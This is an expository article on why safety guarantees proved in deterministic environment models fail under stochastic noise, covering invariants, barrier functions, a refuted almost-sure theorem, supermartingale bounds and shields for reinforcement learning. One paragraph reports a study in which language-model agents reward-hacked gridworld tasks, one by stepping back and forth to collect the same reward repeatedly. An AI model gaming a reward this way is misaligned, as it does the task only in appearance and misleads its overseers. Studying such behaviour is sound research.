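# Why safety guarantees proved in deterministic models often fail in stochastic ones

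## What a safety proof promises and what it assumes

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets a stated requirement. Engineers first applied it to circuits and programs. Researchers now also apply it to robots and software agents that learn by reinforcement learning, which means trying out actions and adjusting to the rewards that follow. A safety requirement states that something must never happen, such as a robot falling or two aircraft colliding. Proving that a system meets such a requirement requires a mathematical description of the system's surroundings, called the environment model. The proof is about this model rather than the physical world.

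Many safety proofs assume a deterministic model of the environment, in which the same action in the same state always has the same result. Real environments are more often stochastic. Wheels slip, sensors misread, and people change their minds, so the same action in the same state can have different results, each with some probability. How much of a safety guarantee still holds under these conditions depends on what its proof assumed.

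### The guarantee as a conditional

A safety guarantee is a conditional. If the environment model M is right, the system stays safe, because every run of M satisfies the specification. A run is a sequence of states and actions from the start onwards, and the specification is the formal statement of what counts as safe. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, write the conditional as a formula, which in words comes to this:

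(M satisfies the specification) and (the assumptions hold) ⇒ (the real system satisfies the specification)

The proof establishes a statement about M. Whether the assumptions hold depends on motors, cameras and weather, so further proof inside M cannot settle it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes formal verification as "a 100% guarantee given specified assumptions", and adds that current methods cannot give strong assurances about the behaviour of the most capable AI systems.

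Authors specify some assumptions much more carefully than others. Li and colleagues collected 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees from 104 papers on cyber-physical systems, machines such as cars and drones in which software controls physical parts. When they labelled the assumptions by subject, 53.8% of the labels were for modelling and only 8.5% for sensing and perception. They conclude that many analyses take accurate sensing for granted without stating it, so the low figure probably understates how much the proofs depend on sensors. They cite Yang's safety proof as an exception, which holds only if at most k measurements go missing in any window of m. Engineers can test such a condition on the real machine.

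### States, actions and policies

The usual environment model in this field is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) defines it by a finite set of states, an initial state, a set of actions, and a function P that gives a probability distribution P(s, a) over next states for each state s and each action a available in s. The agent sees the current state s and picks an action a, and the next state is drawn from P(s, a). A deterministic environment model is the special case in which every distribution puts probability 1 on a single next state, which we can write as f(s, a).

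A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions from what it observes. It can depend on the whole history or only on the present state. In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the agent sees the state only through observations that depend on it, such as a blurred camera image or a noisy position reading.

The horizon of a proof is the number of steps, or the length of time, for which the guarantee is meant to hold. It may be infinite, or it may be the length of a mission or the life of a battery. Most proofs with an infinite horizon work by finding an invariant, which is a set of states that the system never leaves once it is inside.

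A shield is a component that blocks any action that an environment model shows to be unsafe, regardless of what the agent has learned. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), an early paper on the idea, describes how to compute a shield from a specification and a simplified environment model.

### Choice, chance and two kinds of stochastic model

An MDP can contain both randomness and nondeterminism, which are easy to confuse. Volk and colleagues use the example of Orchard, a children's board game in which players try to pick all the fruit before a raven arrives. The die roll is random, with probability 1/6 for each of the six faces. If the die shows a basket, the player may pick any fruit left on the trees. This choice is nondeterministic because the rules attach no probability to it. Once a policy settles the choice, only chance remains, so every event in the game has a definite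 probability.

Nondeterminism can also represent what the designer does not know. *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* (2020) gives the example of several computers that take turns accessing a shared counter. Nobody knows the order in which they will get access, and there is no good reason to assign probabilities to the possible orders. The environment model therefore allows every order, and the proof has to hold for all of them.

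The same physical fact can enter an environment model in either form. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a survey article, describes a drone that flies between buildings in a southwest wind. As an MDP, the environment model gives a probability that the wind pushes the drone off course into a building. The article then removes the probabilities and lets an imaginary opponent decide where the wind blows. A freak gust now counts for as much as a common one. A proof against the opponent is stronger and needs no wind data, but it may be impossible to get: a drone among erratic aircraft may have no action that rules out a collision. (The article calls the game against the opponent a deterministic model, because it contains no probabilities. In the vocabulary used here it is nondeterministic.)

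"Stochastic model" can mean either an environment model with random transitions or a neural network whose output varies. A language model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and a separate procedure then draws one token from that distribution. The randomness comes from the draw, and a setting called temperature controls how much there is. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a low temperature concentrates probability on the highest-scoring tokens. A temperature of exactly zero would mean dividing by zero, so software usually takes the top token instead, or does something close to that. *Large Language Models* (2026) derives the top-token rule as the mathematical limit when the temperature approaches zero.

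The two meanings are independent. A network can sample its output in a deterministic environment or compute it deterministically in a noisy one. In an MDP, sampled output is a property of the policy and a slippery floor is a property of the transitions, so a proof that covers one doesn't necessarily cover the other.

### Three strengths of safety

In a stochastic model, "the system is safe" can mean several things. Safety is sure if no possible run is unsafe, and almost-sure if the unsafe runs have total probability zero. Bounded-risk safety allows unsafe runs as long as their total probability stays below a stated limit.

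Sure and almost-sure safety coincide in finite MDPs, as Doyen, Massart and Shirmohammadi (2013) note in *Limit Synchronization in Markov Decision Processes*. A system that violates a safety requirement does so after finitely many steps. The probability of those steps is a product of finitely many positive numbers, so it is positive. So if even one unsafe run is possible, the unsafe runs have positive total probability, and almost-sure safety fails along with sure safety. Sure safety therefore depends only on which outcomes are possible, not on how probable they are.

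Requirements that something eventually happens behave differently, because they can hold almost surely (with probability 1) without holding surely (in every possible outcome). Someone who tosses a fair coin until it shows heads will succeed with probability 1, although an endless row of tails remains possible. Almost-sure and sure safety can also differ when the state is continuous. For example, a robot whose position follows a smooth distribution may have probability zero of touching one exact point, even though touching it is possible.

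A bounded-risk safety guarantee needs a probability limit and usually a horizon. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with a horizon of 15 steps and a threshold of 0.05. For each action, their tool computes the probability of reaching an unsafe state within the horizon if the agent takes that action and then acts as safely as possible. Actions whose probability exceeds the threshold count as unsafe. According to the *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), such guarantees are easier to obtain for complex systems, but they may miss rare events and combine badly with verification methods that require each component to be always correct.

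### The robot on the ledge

A small example shows where a safety proof depends on its assumptions. A robot patrols a narrow ledge around a building, with the wall on one side and a drop on the other. The ledge has 20 cells. Cells 1 to 10 run east along the south wall to the corner, and cells 11 to 20 run north along the east wall. Each cell is a state, and one more state, "fallen", represents the robot having gone over the edge. The robot can move east, west, north or south, and moving east from cell 10 makes it fall.

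The policy permits the robot to move east or west in cells 2 to 9, west or north in cell 10, north or south in cells 11 to 19, and only back along the ledge at each end. The specification requires that the robot never enter the state "fallen" over an infinite horizon. The proof is by induction on the number of steps.

1. The robot starts in cell 1, which is on the ledge.
2. Suppose that after t steps it stands in some ledge cell s. The robot sees that it is in s, so the policy picks a move from the list for s.
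3. The map of the ledge is correct, and on this map every move on the list for s ends in a ledge cell.
4. The move succeeds, and the robot arrives in the cell that the map gives for it. After t + 1 steps it is therefore still on the ledge.
5. By induction the robot is on the ledge after any number of steps. "Fallen" is not a ledge cell, so the robot never falls.

The ledge cells form an invariant. A proof of this kind must show that the invariant contains the initial states, that every transition preserves it, and that it contains no bad state. *Simplifying Safety Proofs with Forward-Backward Reasoning and Prophecy* (2026) calls these three obligations initiation, consecution and safety, respectively. On the ledge, consecution takes 38 checks, one for each permitted move in each cell, and these cover a patrol of any length.

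Line 2 assumes full visibility. If the robot is in cell 10 but mistakes it for cell 9, it can go over the edge by moving east, because the list for cell 9 permits that move. This can happen even when the map is correct and the motors work properly.

Line 3 uses a known environment model, so someone must have surveyed the ledge, and the survey must still be accurate. If cell 14 has crumbled since the survey, all 38 checks are still correct for the map, but the robot falls.

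The proof uses determinism at line 4, where "the robot chooses north" becomes "the robot arrives one cell further north". This assumption is stronger than the proof needs. Suppose the wheels sometimes spin and leave the robot where it was. A move east from cell 3 then ends in cell 3 or cell 4, both on the ledge, and the induction still works if we replace "the cell" with "one of the cells that the map allows". We don't need to know how often the wheels spin. An invariant therefore still holds when the outcome is uncertain, as long as every possible outcome lies inside it. The safe region that *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* computes for the drone relies on this principle. From each state in the region, the agent has an action that keeps it there whatever the wind does.

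### Why researchers begin with toy worlds

Deterministic models are common in the literature, although no one builds robots for worlds this simple. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) also uses one to explain what it means for a policy to be safe over a whole run. Its agent follows a fixed policy in a known environment with deterministic dynamics. One advantage of such models is that the proofs are short enough for a person to check. Even the Orchard game, which a child can play, has around 22,500 states in its full version.

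Failures are also easy to understand. If a safety property fails in a finite environment model, a finite sequence of states violates it, as *k-Step Relative Inductive Generalization* (2010) states in its definitions. Suppose the designer of the ledge robot had put "east" on the list for cell 10 by mistake. The counterexample would be a walk from cell 1 to cell 10 followed by one more step east, and a reader could see from it which entry to delete.

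A failure in a toy world is also stronger evidence than a success there. If someone claims that a method is safe in every environment of some class, a failure in one small environment from that class refutes the claim. For methods without a proof, the inference is weaker but still useful. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) proposes a set of environments as minimal safety checks, built on grids of at most ten by ten cells partly to keep confounding factors out of the experiments. The paper argues that an algorithm that misbehaves in them is unlikely to behave safely in a far more complicated setting. The environments are simple but not all deterministic, since one contains a cell that switches the agent off half the time.

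Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, put four language models through the same grids, and their results show how much a readable setting helps. In a task that rewards driving laps, GPT-5-mini stepped back and forth between two cells to collect the same reward repeatedly. In the task with the off switch, one version of the Qwen3 model scored very well on safety, but its recorded reasoning showed that it had walked into the switch-off cell by accident, mistaking it for an object to pick up. In a larger environment, that score could easily have passed for good behaviour. These failures concern the reward and the agent's understanding of its task, and have little to do with noise. Even a perfect score would not have shown how the agents behave when moves go wrong.

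Noise must be added separately. Pranger and Könighofer add it with a cliff of slippery tiles, on which the agent slides north or south with probability 0.1, possibly into lava. In a much milder version for the ledge, each move succeeds with probability 0.999, and the robot slips over the edge with probability p = 0.001, independently at each step. The robot still sees which cell it is in, and its map is still correct and now includes p.

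## Random noise over long runs

On the ledge where each move carries a probability p = 0.001 of slipping over the edge, the robot survives a single step with probability 1 − p. It survives T steps only if it survives every one of them, so the probability of a fall within T steps is

1 − (1 − p)^T

If a robot has the same independent probability p of falling at each step, its probability of falling within T steps is 1 − (1 − p)^T. For p = 0.001, this is 9.5% for 100 steps and 63% for 1,000, and about half of such robots would have fallen by step 693. For any p above zero, (1 − p)^T shrinks towards zero as T grows, so the robot eventually falls with probability 1.

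The calculation treats the slips as independent, but the formula still gives an upper limit on the risk if each step fails with probability at most p, whatever happened before it. Wheels that wear down would break this condition, and so would an error that several AI agents share.

A wider ledge makes a fall much less likely. Suppose the ledge is two cells deep and the robot patrols the inner row. A slip, again with probability p = 0.001, now moves the robot to the outer row. From there it tries to step back and falls only if it slips again, so the risk of a fall is about p² per step, or one in a million.

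| Steps | Risk of a fall, one row | Risk of a fall, two rows |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | practically 100% | 63% |

The extra row raises the average time to a fall from 1,000 steps to about a million. That may be enough for an hour-long patrol, but a robot that patrols forever will still fall with probability 1.

*EigenSafe* (Jang, Park and colleagues, 2025) describes the general pattern. If the policy depends only on the present state, and the system can get from any safe state to any other before it fails, then under mild technical conditions the probability of still being safe after t steps is close to c · φ(x) · γ^t for large t. Here c is a constant, φ(x) depends on the starting state x, and γ is between 0 and 1 and is the same for every starting state. In the paper's example, a small grid where the agent moves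 in its intended direction with probability 0.6, the survival curves from three different starting cells soon fall at the same rate. On the ledge, γ is 0.999 with one row and about 0.999999 with two. A robot that starts in the outer row is only about 0.1% less likely to survive a long patrol than one that starts in the inner row, because nearly all the risk comes from later steps.

Jang and colleagues also point out that, unless a system can be made safe with probability 1, the probability of staying safe over an infinite horizon is typically zero from every state, so it can't be used to rank states. They therefore use γ to compare policies and φ to compare states.

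### Noise that can reach any state

No set of cells on the two-row ledge is an invariant, because one slip can move the robot from the inner row to the outer row, and a second can make it fall. If a kerb along the edge prevented that fall, the two rows together would form an invariant, and the patrol would be safe for ever.

Engineers who know a limit on the disturbance can also get such a guarantee for other systems by assuming that the noise, like the wind around the drone, will always be as harmful as that limit allows. This often makes the machine overcautious, since the worst disturbance rarely comes at every step.

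Many common noise models put no limit on the size of a disturbance. A Gaussian (bell-curve) disturbance has a positive probability of exceeding any given size. If such a disturbance can move the system from any state to any other in one step, the only set the system is certain never to leave is the whole state space, which includes the unsafe states.

Cosner, Culbertson and Ames (2024), in *Bounding Stochastic Safety*, give an example in which the controller picks a number u at each step, and the next state is u plus a Gaussian disturbance with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The state is safe if it lies between −1 and 1. The best choice is always u = 0, but the next state still has a 32% chance of falling outside that range. The probability of staying safe for ten steps is only about 2%, even though the controller observes the full state, uses an exact model and acts optimally.

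According to Mestres, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions*, unbounded noise drives the state out of the safe set in finite time with probability 1. This is true when the chance of leaving at each step never drops below some positive level, as in a corridor of fixed width, but not always when the safe set is unbounded. For example, someone who walks unsteadily away from a cliff may never fall off, because the risk drops so fast with distance that all the later risks add up to less than 1. In both cases the noise can still push the state out of the safe set, so safety is no longer certain.

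### Barrier functions without noise

Robots move through continuous space, where nobody can check an invariant cell by cell. The usual tool there is a control barrier function. It is a smooth function h of the state that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, state the standard condition for deterministic systems: in every safe state, some available control must satisfy

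dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The simplest choice is α(h) = h.

A robot drives towards a wall, and h is its distance from the wall in metres. The condition dh/dt ≥ −h limits its approach speed to 1 metre per second at a distance of 1 metre, and to 10 centimetres per second at 10 centimetres. If the robot starts 1 metre away and always drives as fast as the condition allows, its distance after t seconds is e^(−t) metres. It is about 7 millimetres away after five seconds, and it never reaches the wall.

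The barrier condition is based on Nagumo's theorem, by which a system can stay in a sufficiently regular set for ever if, at each point of the boundary, some control moves it inwards or along the boundary. At the boundary h is zero, so the barrier condition becomes dh/dt ≥ 0, as the theorem requires. Designers can therefore check one inequality at each state instead of analysing all possible trajectories. They can also enforce the inequality while the machine runs, using a safety filter that changes the control chosen for the task as little as possible to satisfy it.

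### A theorem with probability 1

Clark (2020), in *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems*, set out to extend this method to systems with Gaussian noise. The paper appeared in the journal *Automatica* in 2021. Its model is

dx = (f(x) + g(x)u) dt + σ(x) dW

The first term is the deterministic motion under control u. The second is noise of strength σ(x), driven by a Brownian motion W, which is the limit of a random walk as its steps become smaller and more frequent. At time t, the displacement of W from its start follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance t.

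Along such a jagged path h has no ordinary derivative. It does have a drift, which is the average rate at which it changes. The drift contains a correction for the curvature of h, because noise shifts the average of a curved function. For h = 1 − x², for instance, noise of strength σ lowers the average of h by σ² per unit of time. Clark replaced dh/dt in the deterministic condition with this drift:

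drift of h ≥ −h

According to the theorem, a system that starts in the safe set stays there forever with probability 1 if the controller always meets this condition. Three later theorems in the paper depend on this one, directly or indirectly. Clark also simulated several agents that had to avoid collisions, and reported that the method kept them safe.

*Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (So, Clark and Fan, 2023) refutes the theorem with a very simple example. The original theorem was Clark's. Let the state be a Brownian motion with no control, let the safe set be the numbers from zero upwards, and let h(x) = x. The condition holds strictly inside the safe set, because the drift of h is zero and −h is negative there. By the theorem, a Brownian motion that starts above zero would never go below it.

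Random noise can make a path that starts at x = 1 likely to cross zero over a long run, even though the mean position stays at 1. By symmetry, a path that has touched zero is equally likely to be above or below zero at any later time t, so the probability of having crossed by time t is twice the probability of being below zero at time t. At time 1, the position has a standard deviation of 1 and is below zero with probability 16%, so 32% of paths have crossed. At time 100, the standard deviation is 10, and 92% have crossed. The mean doesn't change because paths that have wandered far up offset those that have gone below zero.

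The drift condition restricts the average of h over all paths, but safety depends on the lowest value of h on each path. A deterministic system has only one path from a given start under a given policy, so the average at each time is just the value of h on that path, and restricting the average also restricts the lowest value.

Nishimura and Hoshino (2022), in *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems With Quantitative Evaluation of Probability*, had also noted that Clark's theorem contradicted another published result, under which paths leave the safe set with positive probability. They constructed a controlled system that meets the theorem's condition but can still leave the safe set. By late 2023, So and colleagues had listed five papers that used the guarantee. *Automatica* published a comment by So and Fan in 2025, four years after the theorem.

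### The gap in the induction

Clark's proof is an induction, like the one for the ledge, but it counts crossings of a level instead of steps.

1. Pick a small level θ, no higher than the starting value of h.
2. Divide time at the moments when h crosses θ. These moments are stopping times, meaning that an observer can tell when each has come without seeing the future. Between them, h is alternately below θ and above it.
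3. Define a comparison process U that starts at θ. While h is below θ, U receives the same noise as h and a drift of −θ. While h is above θ, U stands still.
4. Show by induction over the intervals that U never rises above h.
5. U drifts downwards by at most θ per unit of time, so a standard inequality limits the probability that it falls below −ε by time t to θt/ε. Choosing θ small enough makes this as small as one likes, and h, which lies above U, is then safe as well.

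So and colleagues traced the error to step 4. The induction covers all of time only if the crossing times tend to infinity. But a Brownian path that touches a level crosses it infinitely often within any interval after that, however short. The following stopping times therefore all fall at the same instant with probability 1, so the induction runs through infinitely many intervals of length zero and never gets past that instant.

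An ordinary smooth path would not behave this way, which may be why the step looked harmless. The infinitely many crossings also have a separate effect, which mathematicians measure using local time, a measure of how much a path lingers at a level. Local time pulls h below the comparison process, and Clark's U does not include it.

### What certainty costs at the boundary

Clark's paper also constructs a reciprocal barrier function B, which behaves like 1/h and goes to infinity at the boundary. The condition on B sets an upper limit on its drift. Clark proved this version with the same induction over crossings, so the proof had the same gap. Although So and colleagues could neither repair that proof nor find a counterexample, they proved the theorem another way, so the probability of 1 is correct for B.

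Over any finite period, their proof bounds B from above by a process that starts at a finite value, drifts upwards at a limited rate and includes a finite allowance M for local time. The probability that this process exceeds a level K goes to zero as K grows. B would have to exceed every K for the system to reach the boundary, so the system reaches it with probability 0. The argument fails for h because its boundary is only a finite distance away, and M may already exceed that distance. Researchers still use the reciprocal version, for example in *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability* (2026).

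The guarantee requires control effort that grows without limit near the boundary. With B = 1/h, the corrected condition written in terms of h contains an extra term σ²/h, where σ is now the strength of the noise in h. Close to the boundary, the controller must therefore push inwards with a drift of about σ²/h. For σ = 1, this drift is 10 at a distance of 0.1 and 100 at a distance of 0.01.

So and colleagues then asked how fast the push has to grow, and found a sharp threshold. If the ratio of drift to σ² is at least 1/(2h), the system never reaches the boundary. If the ratio grows only as a lower power of 1/h, such as 1/√h, the system reaches the boundary with positive probability, provided the noise does not fade away. A push of 1/√h also becomes infinite at the boundary, so under such noise an unlimited push is necessary but not sufficient, contrary to what some earlier work had suggested.

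Nishimura and Hoshino conclude that safety with probability 1 generally requires either noise that vanishes at the boundary of the safe set or a control input that grows without bound there. Such noise is rare. Wind, for example, does not die down when a drone gets close to a building. The unbounded input is not possible in practice, because no motor delivers unlimited force.

For bounded controls, Nishimura and Hoshino give a safety probability below 1. In one of their examples, the state must stay between −1 and 1, the control can add a drift of at most 1, and the noise has strength 0.01. They give a probability of 0.865 that the state stays safe for all time, which cannot be right. Their proof limits the chance that the state, once close to the boundary, crosses it before returning to a certain margin. But with constant noise, a bounded control and a bounded safe set, the state comes close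 again and again, and eventually it crosses. The figure of 0.865 leaves out this accumulated risk, which is also why the robot on the two-row ledge falls.

### Bounds over a finite horizon

What usually replaces the lost guarantee is a limit on the probability of failure within a stated number of steps. Its mathematical basis is the supermartingale, a random quantity whose expected next value, given the past, is never higher than its present value. A gambler's money in a fair or unfavourable game is an example. Ville's inequality says that for a supermartingale X that is never negative, and any λ > 0,

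P(X ever reaches λ) ≤ E[X₀] / λ

where E[X₀] is the expected starting value. A gambler who starts with 1 coin and cannot borrow has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever holding 20.

Using this for safety requires a function V of the state that is small in safe places and large in unsafe ones. On the two-row ledge, let V be 0 in the inner row, p in the outer row and 1 after a fall. From the inner row, the robot moves to the outer row with probability p, so the expected next value of V is p × p = p². From the outer row, it falls with probability p, so the expected next value is p × 1 = p, the same as the current value. The expected rise in V is therefore at most p² per step. Cosner and colleagues use the term c-martingale for a process whose expected rise per step is at most c.

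A small correction turns V into a supermartingale. For a patrol of T steps, let X_t = V_t + p²(T − t), which adds an allowance of p² for every step still to come. The allowance shrinks by p² at each step and cancels the average rise of V. X starts at p²T, is never negative, and is at least 1 if the robot has fallen. Ville's inequality with λ = 1 gives

P(fall within T steps) ≤ p²T

The bound for 1,000 steps is 0.1%, almost exactly the true risk. For a million steps it is 100%, which is uninformative, while the true risk is 63%. The calculation uses one average per row and no list of possible paths, so the method can be applied to systems far too large to enumerate.

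Designers who already have a barrier function can use it to construct V. *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2023) takes a function h bounded above by M and uses M − h, which is never negative and grows as the system approaches the boundary. Similar bounds hold in continuous time. *A Time-to-Collision Barrier Function Approach to Collision Avoidance for Stochastic Systems* (2026) uses a function B that is large in unsafe states, starts at γ and has a drift of at most β. The probability of failure by time T is then at most γ + βT. If B also tends to fall back strongly enough when it is high, the bound improves to 1 − (1 − γ)e^(−βT), which rises towards 1 in the same way as the risk on the one-row ledge.

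These bounds can be very loose, as Jang and colleagues point out in criticising them. Cosner and colleagues tighten them with Freedman's inequality, which also accounts for how widely h varies from step to step. Suppose that h can never exceed 10, starts at 5 and does not fall on average. Suppose also that each step has a standard deviation of at most 0.1 and never takes h more than 1 below its expected value. Over 100 steps, Ville's inequality limits the risk to 50%, while Freedman's limits it to 0.3%. To use the tighter bound, the designer must know the spread of the noise as well as its average.

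### Learned certificates

Finding a suitable V by hand is hard for a system with complicated dynamics. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, train a neural network to represent it, together with a second network for the policy. The task is to reach a target region without entering an unsafe one, with probability at least q. Their certificate, a reach-avoid supermartingale, is a continuous function V with four properties:

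1. V is never negative.
2. V is at most 1 in every initial state.
3. V is at least 1/(1 − q) in every unsafe state.
4. Outside the target, wherever V is at most 1/(1 − q), its expected value falls by at least some fixed ε > 0 at every step.

For q = 0.95, the threshold in the third condition is 20. The quantity starts at 1 or below and must reach 20 for the system to become unsafe, so by Ville's inequality the probability of this is at most 5%. Under the fourth condition, the quantity falls by ε on average, which cannot continue forever because it cannot go below zero. So with probability 1, either the system reaches the target or the quantity climbs to 20.

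A guarantee of safety with positive probability can hold over an infinite horizon, even though risk accumulates with each step, if the task ends. For example, a robot walking along a one-row ledge from cell 1 to a door at cell 20 takes 19 steps and falls with probability 1.9%. Once it reaches the door, it faces no further risk. If the robot instead patrols the ledge forever, no such guarantee is possible, because it is certain to fall eventually.

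Žikelić and colleagues compare their certificate with a Lyapunov function, the classical tool for proving that a deterministic system settles down. A Lyapunov function decreases along every path, so the set of states where it lies below any given level is invariant. With noise, the function decreases only on average and can rise along individual paths, so these sets are no longer invariant. The ratio between the starting level and the unsafe level then determines the guaranteed probability of safety. Requiring q = 1 would make the unsafe level infinite, and the method excludes that case whenever there is an unsafe region to avoid. The reciprocal barrier function is infinite at the boundary, but only with the unlimited control described above.

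The method can train a policy from scratch, check an existing one, or adjust one that fails the check. It was tested on three reinforcement learning tasks with random disturbances. Earlier methods often approximated the continuous system with a finite Markov decision process (MDP). The approximation error grows with every step, so a longer horizon needs a larger MDP. The learned certificate avoids this problem, but it still requires a known model of the environment, including the distribution of the disturbance.

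### Probabilistic barrier functions on a walking robot

Mestres and colleagues take a more direct route and put the probability into the barrier condition itself. In every safe state, some control must satisfy

P(h(next state) ≥ α h(present state)) ≥ 1 − δ

with α between 0 and 1. If h is not negative now and this inequality on h holds, h is not negative at the next step either. The chance of staying safe for H steps is therefore at least (1 − δ)^H, the ledge formula again. Designers can also run it backwards. To be safe with probability 95% over 1,000 steps, they need a δ of about 0.00005, or one failure in some 20,000 steps.

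The distribution of the noise is often unknown, so the paper offers several ways to check the condition. One needs only an average and an upper limit, another needs an average and a variance, and two use recorded samples of the noise. Guarantees based on samples include a second probability to account for the chance that the samples are unrepresentative.

In simulation, a four-legged robot walked down a corridor while Gaussian noise pushed it sideways. With δ = 0.1 and 20 steps, the formula guarantees only that the robot stays safe with probability at least 0.9^20, or about 12%. In 400 runs per method, the robot left the corridor far less often than the 88% this allows. Some of this caution limited how much noise the methods could handle. The method that uses only averages found no permitted control once the noise reached a standard deviation of 0.03, whereas one of the sample-based methods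 still worked at almost 0.21.

For the hardware test, Mestres and colleagues had a Unitree GO2, a commercial four-legged robot, cross a course at 1 metre per second. The course was 3 metres long and 1 metre wide, with a ramp that sloped to one side and slippery plates on top. They compared the plain walking controller, a safety filter that used the ordinary barrier condition as if there were no disturbance, and a probabilistic filter based on 5,000 recorded steps on the course. The slope consistently pushed the robot out of the safe region under the plain controller and the ordinary filter. With the probabilistic filter, the robot succeeded in four of five runs.

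The ordinary filter's failure is more informative, because that filter enforced a condition that guarantees safety in the deterministic model. The slope's steady sideways push may have caused part of the failure, and a better deterministic model could include it. Five runs, four of them successful, are too few to test the promised probability, since a true success rate anywhere from roughly 30% to 99% could easily produce that result. The team had also recorded its 5,000 steps on the same ramp, and the guarantee assumes the disturbance has the same distribution in every state and at every time.

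## Safe reinforcement learning when the dynamics are not known

The bounds on random noise assumed a known environment model, or at least a known disturbance distribution. A reinforcement learning agent usually starts with neither. It learns what its actions do by trying them, and some of them cause harm. A guarantee that covers the learning period must therefore rely on prior knowledge, and the available methods differ mainly in how much they require.

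### Building a shield step by step

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* describes how to compute a shield before the agent starts learning. Its example is a car heading for a cliff. The car has to brake long before the edge, so a shield that checks only one step ahead would intervene too late.

To show the calculation, we can give the ledge robot momentum. Suppose it drives east along cells 1 to 10 at a speed of 0, 1, 2 or 3 cells per step. At each step it raises or lowers its speed by one or keeps it the same, then moves at the new speed. If it passes cell 10, it falls.

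1. The designer writes a finite environment model that contains only what matters for safety. Here that is the robot's cell and speed, 40 combinations in all, plus the state "fallen". The model may be coarse, but it must allow every behaviour that the real environment can show.
2. The designer turns the specification into an automaton, a small machine that reads the run step by step and enters a bad state if the run violates the specification. For "never fall", two states are enough, but some requirements need memory. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use a grid world in which an agent that touches a bomb must reach a medic within ten steps and stay there for one more. The automaton for this rule has 22 states.
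3. The algorithm combines the two into a product, in which each state is a pair of an environment state and an automaton state. The grid world has 225 cells, so its product has 225 × 22 = 4,950 states. In the product, even a rule with memory takes the simple form "never enter a bad pair".
4. The algorithm finds the safe region by deletion. It first deletes the bad pairs. It then deletes every state in which each available action could lead to a deleted state, and repeats this until nothing changes. For the robot, the first round deletes cell 10 at speeds 2 and 3 and cell 9 at speed 3, because even a braking robot would pass the corner from there. The second round deletes cell 8 at speed 3, because braking there leads to cell 10 at speed 2. The other 36 states remain.
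5. The shield blocks every action that could leave the safe region. In cell 8 at speed 2, for instance, the robot must brake.

The shield can either give the agent a list of permitted actions to choose from or replace a forbidden action after the agent chooses it. The guarantee holds from the first step of training and for any learning algorithm, because the proof doesn't depend on how the agent chooses.

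The algorithm assumes that an opponent decides whatever the environment model leaves open, so even a rare fault can severely restrict what the robot may do. Suppose that braking sometimes fails and leaves the speed unchanged. The opponent can make it fail every time, so the deletion removes every state in which the robot is moving. Only the ten states with speed 0 remain, and the shield never lets the robot start moving.

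If the designer leaves brake failure out of the model, the robot can drive, but the guarantee no longer applies to a robot whose brakes can fail. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) explicitly requires the model to include every transition that may occur, however unlikely.

### A budget for risk

A probabilistic shield lets the robot move by accepting some risk. The simplest kind compares the risk of each action with a threshold, but this does not limit the risk of a whole run. Pranger and Könighofer's example uses a horizon of 15 steps and a threshold of 0.05. With these values, on the one-row ledge with p = 0.001, the risk of a fall within 15 steps is 1.5%, below the threshold, so the shield permits every move along the ledge at every step. The probability that the robot has fallen after 1,000 steps is 63%.

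Hamel-De le Court and colleagues instead give the whole run a violation budget. The shield stores a number y, the probability of a violation that it may still allow, which starts at the chosen limit for the run. When the agent takes action a in state s, each possible next state s′ receives a new budget v(s′), under two conditions:

- v(s′) is at least β(s′), an upper bound on the risk from s′ if the agent acts as safely as possible from then on.
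- The average of the new budgets, weighted by the transition probabilities P(s, a, s′), is at most y.

If no such division exists, the shield blocks the action. In a state that violates the specification, β is 1, so the budget is also 1. The budget is therefore a supermartingale that starts at the limit and reaches 1 if a violation occurs. By Ville's inequality, the probability of a violation is at most the starting budget.

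On the two-row ledge, a robot is allowed a total risk of 1% over a patrol of 1,000 steps. The inner row accounts for about 0.1%, which leaves about 0.9% for shortcuts through the outer row. Each step in the outer row adds about 0.1%, so the robot can take roughly nine of them.

*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) uses a simpler scheme with two policies. The task policy optimizes the reward, and the backup policy minimizes risk. At step t, the task policy may act only if the risk of taking its action and then following the backup policy for the rest of the run is below a threshold ε_t. If the thresholds add up to ε, the task policy adds at most ε to the risk of running the backup policy alone.

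Dividing ε evenly over the steps is usually far too strict. If ε is 1% over 1,000 steps, each step's threshold is 0.001%. Even the safest patrol of the inner row has a remaining risk of nearly 0.1% at the start, so the backup policy would be in control until about the last ten steps. Goodall and Belardinelli therefore also describe a less cautious rule, which subtracts only the immediate risk of each step from what remains of ε.

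They compared their method with ProbShield, which divides a budget among the next states, on four tasks with known probabilities. Their method earned more reward on all four because ProbShield makes the agent learn from a much larger set of choices. Both methods roughly met their safety thresholds. On a streaming task, for example, their method was safe in 95.1% of runs against a threshold of 96%, a gap no larger than the measurement error.

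### When the probabilities are estimates

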